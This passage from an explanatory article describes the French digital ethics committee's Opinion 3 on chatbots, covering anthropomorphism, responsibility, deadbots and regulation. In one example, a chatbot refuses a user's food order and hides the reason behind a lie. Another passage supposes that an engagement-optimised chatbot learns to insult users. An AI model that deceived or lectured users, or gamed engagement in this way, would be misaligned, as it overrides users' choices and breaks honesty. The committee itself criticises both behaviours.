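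A decree of May 2024 created a permanent committee, the CCNEN, to continue the work. The CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination de ses membres* (2025) names the twenty people appointed that September, with Kirchner as president. Six of them had belonged to the CNPEN. Lazaro is not among the twenty, but this is weak evidence of how his colleagues regarded him, because ministers and the heads of French academies, courts and research bodies proposed the candidates.

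### Opinion 3: users who supply the meaning

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that talks with people in ordinary language, by voice or in writing. Two members, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum, led the work on Opinion 3 as co-rapporteurs. Devillers is a computer scientist at Sorbonne University who studies the emotional side of spoken exchanges with machines. Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher at the CEA, a French public research organisation.

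The committee began by consulting the public with a questionnaire that covered, among other things, whether a chatbot may lie and whether it should tell a third party when its user insults it. About a hundred people and organisations replied (96, according to one annex). Many of the academics among them worked in law or computer science, and some respondents built chatbots for a living. The committee did not consider the replies representative and did not tally them, but it spent three working sessions reviewing them.

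The replies often contradicted one another. Some people thought a chatbot had to seem human to be usable, while others wanted to ban it from saying "I". Developers accepted that a chatbot would sometimes give wrong information, whereas users saw its mistakes as design faults. Some respondents saw no more harm in insulting a chatbot than in insulting a refrigerator. Others thought the habit degraded the person doing it and could carry over to conversations with people.

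The committee's own reasoning starts from people's tendency, much older than computers, to attribute thoughts, desires and a gender to whatever speaks to them, whether an oracle, a statue or a machine. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA played a psychotherapist by turning its users' phrases into questions. Computer scientists still call it the "ELIZA effect" when someone unconsciously treats an exchange with a program as a human conversation.

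Language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next words, encourage this tendency further because they can produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. The committee says that the program only calculates an answer and the user supplies the meaning. It concludes that such models are still not neutral, because their output influences what people believe and decide.

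Telling users that they are talking to a machine helps, but the committee doubts that it is enough, since some people become emotionally involved while knowing exactly what they are talking to. Nor does it want to remove the illusion everywhere. Some psychiatric patients find it easier to trust a chatbot than a doctor, because it does not seem to judge them. The committee therefore wants the limits to depend on the use, and makes four recommendations:

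- manufacturers should limit how far they personify a chatbot, and warn users about the effects of treating it as human;
- anyone talking to a chatbot must receive clear notice that it is a machine, in a form and at a time that suit the situation;
- the default name, pronoun and voice of a public chatbot should avoid bias, especially gender bias, and users of a private one should be able to change them;
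- chatbots for vulnerable people must respect their dignity and autonomy, and medical ones must not invite excessive trust or pass for a doctor.

The reasoning is persuasive, but it weakens the simplest remedy, notice. If notice does not dispel the illusion, protection depends mostly on the limit on personification, and the committee does not tell manufacturers how much personification is too much. A company that sells a "virtual friend" could say that its product needs a warm personality, and a regulator would find little in the text to counter that claim.

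### Responsibility for what a chatbot says

The committee considers it a major risk to society that people might hold the chatbot itself responsible. It argues that a machine is not a moral agent and that artificial intelligence is not a legal person. Responsibility falls on the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data and adjusts the learning, and the manufacturer who puts the product on the market. Their shares depend on the case, though developers and manufacturers always bear some.

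For example, a chatbot that tells a user something false does not intend to deceive, because it does not understand the statement. The committee therefore asks what precautions the manufacturer took against manipulation, or whether it failed to foresee the problem when it chose the data.

Some chatbots are designed to influence their users. In one of the committee's examples, a chatbot refuses to order fast food for a user who has not exercised enough, and could either pretend that the restaurant has run out or explain the medical reasons. The committee accepts that nudging people towards a good choice is not always wrong, but objects to hidden deception even for a good purpose. It recommends that manufacturers disclose any built-in capacity to influence behaviour and obtain the user's consent, which the user can withdraw at any time. It also says they should try to prevent threats and malicious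 manipulation, and let users flag unwanted language. For chatbots used at work, it recommends that manufacturers provide means of control and audit so that an employer can establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

An audit needs a record of the conversation, and the committee admits that keeping one conflicts with the protection of personal data. A larger problem is that someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice would still not know whom to sue. French law was already clearer about cars. The legal annex to Opinion 2 describes an April 2021 rule that presumes the manufacturer, rather than the driver, to be criminally responsible while an automated driving system is switched on and working within its conditions of use. This presumption gives victims and insurers an initial party to pursue. The committee proposed no such presumption for chatbots, perhaps because their uses vary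 more.

### Chatbots that imitate the dead

A "deadbot" is a chatbot that imitates someone who has died, usually after training on that person's messages or recordings. The committee's main example is a young Canadian who used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. He reported that the program seemed to perceive emotions and knew the right thing to say. OpenAI later restricted the access of the Californian computer scientist who had made the simulation possible.

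A Japanese project of 2018 instead used a robot that wore a printed mask of the dead person's face and reproduced only speech and gestures the person had recorded while alive. The robot ran for only 49 days, the traditional period of mourning.

According to the committee, deadbots differ from photographs and recordings because they invent new sentences. One can attribute such a sentence to the dead person only as something he or she could have said, but its effect on the mourner is real. If the chatbot produces an offensive or uncharacteristic sentence, the mourner may wonder whether it was a mistake or a message.

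Consent is also harder to arrange than it is with living users. The dead cannot withdraw it, and the committee sees a problem in letting heirs give it, because they do not inherit personal data under current law. French law lets people leave instructions about their data after death, but lawmakers did not have deadbots in mind when they wrote it.

Some respondents welcomed deadbots as a way to "cheat" death, and others thought they violated human dignity. The committee concedes that dignity is hard to define. In a note, it cites a 1995 decision in which France's highest administrative court allowed a town to ban "dwarf-tossing" shows, even though the performer had agreed to take part and was paid. By the same reasoning, a person's agreement to become a deadbot might not make the deadbot lawful.

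The committee leaves open whether France should ban deadbots. It recommends that parliament legislate only after a wide public debate. It also recommends that developers respect the dignity of the dead and protect the mental health of users, under rules that cover:

- the dead person's consent, and the collection and reuse of the data;
- how long the deadbot may operate;
- its name, its vocabulary and the conditions of its use.

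Putting off the choice was reasonable in 2021, when few people had heard of the technology. The time limit is the most practical of the proposed rules because it protects mourners who find it hard to stop and doesn't require anyone to judge what the dead person would have said.

### Toys, bodies and insults

The other four of the thirteen recommendations cover narrower cases. Public authorities should assess and regulate talking toys, particularly those for young children, because of their effects on language and emotional development. They should also supervise chatbots that use readings such as heart rate, and designers should study whether these chatbots make people dependent. "Guardian angel" chatbots, which would watch over their users' personal data, need a framework to keep protection from becoming paternalism.

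The last of the four is about insults. A chatbot should not return a user's insults or report the user to an authority, and manufacturers should remove insults from the training data. Developers often measure a chatbot's success by how long people keep talking to it. A chatbot that learns from this measure could start insulting users if they tend to respond to insults. Besides the recommendations, the committee set out ten design principles, on matters such as bias and simulated emotion, and eleven research questions.

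### A collective text

Opinion 3 does not show Lazaro's personal view on any of this. The members present adopted it unanimously, but the text doesn't identify them, and his name is not on its list of members. An annex on consent discusses whether constant requests for agreement turn consent into a legal fiction, a worry similar to one he and Daniel Le Métayer raised in 2015. He may have contributed to the annex, but the working group also included Célia Zolynski, a professor of private law, and the worry is common among data protection specialists.

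The committee had already argued in Opinion 2 that only people can be responsible. Opinion 2 rejected the phrase "autonomous vehicle" because autonomy in human beings means setting one's own goals. It also objected to the idea of "delegating" driving to a car, which suggests that some of the driver's responsibility is transferred too. Grinbaum and two other members worked on both texts.

### Changes since 2021

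The committee expected its work on chatbots to become outdated quickly and wanted it to continue over the following three to five years. In 2021 most chatbots still followed strategies their developers had fixed in advance. Those in health care relied on decision trees, as Grinbaum explained in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Chatbots en santé*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 the CNPEN adopted Opinion 7, on generative AI.

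The earlier opinion is still used. The Comité d'éthique du CNRS (2024), the ethics committee of France's national research centre, credited the CNPEN, among others, with clarifying the issues that chatbots raise. Parlier and Lafont (2026) put Opinions 3 and 7 on the reading list for a lecture on the ethics of AI at a Protestant parish in Paris.

The law on telling people that they are talking to a machine has changed more since the committee wrote. At that time, California had required such notice since July 2019 for chatbots used to sell products or influence voters. French law had no equivalent, and the European Union had only a draft. The Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that users are told they are dealing with an AI system, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement.

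The duty has exceptions, including one for cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and attentive person that they are dealing with a machine. The committee's recommendation had no such exception. The committee's account of deadbots gives a reason for caution about the exception, because a mourner can know that the other party is a machine and still forget it during the conversation.
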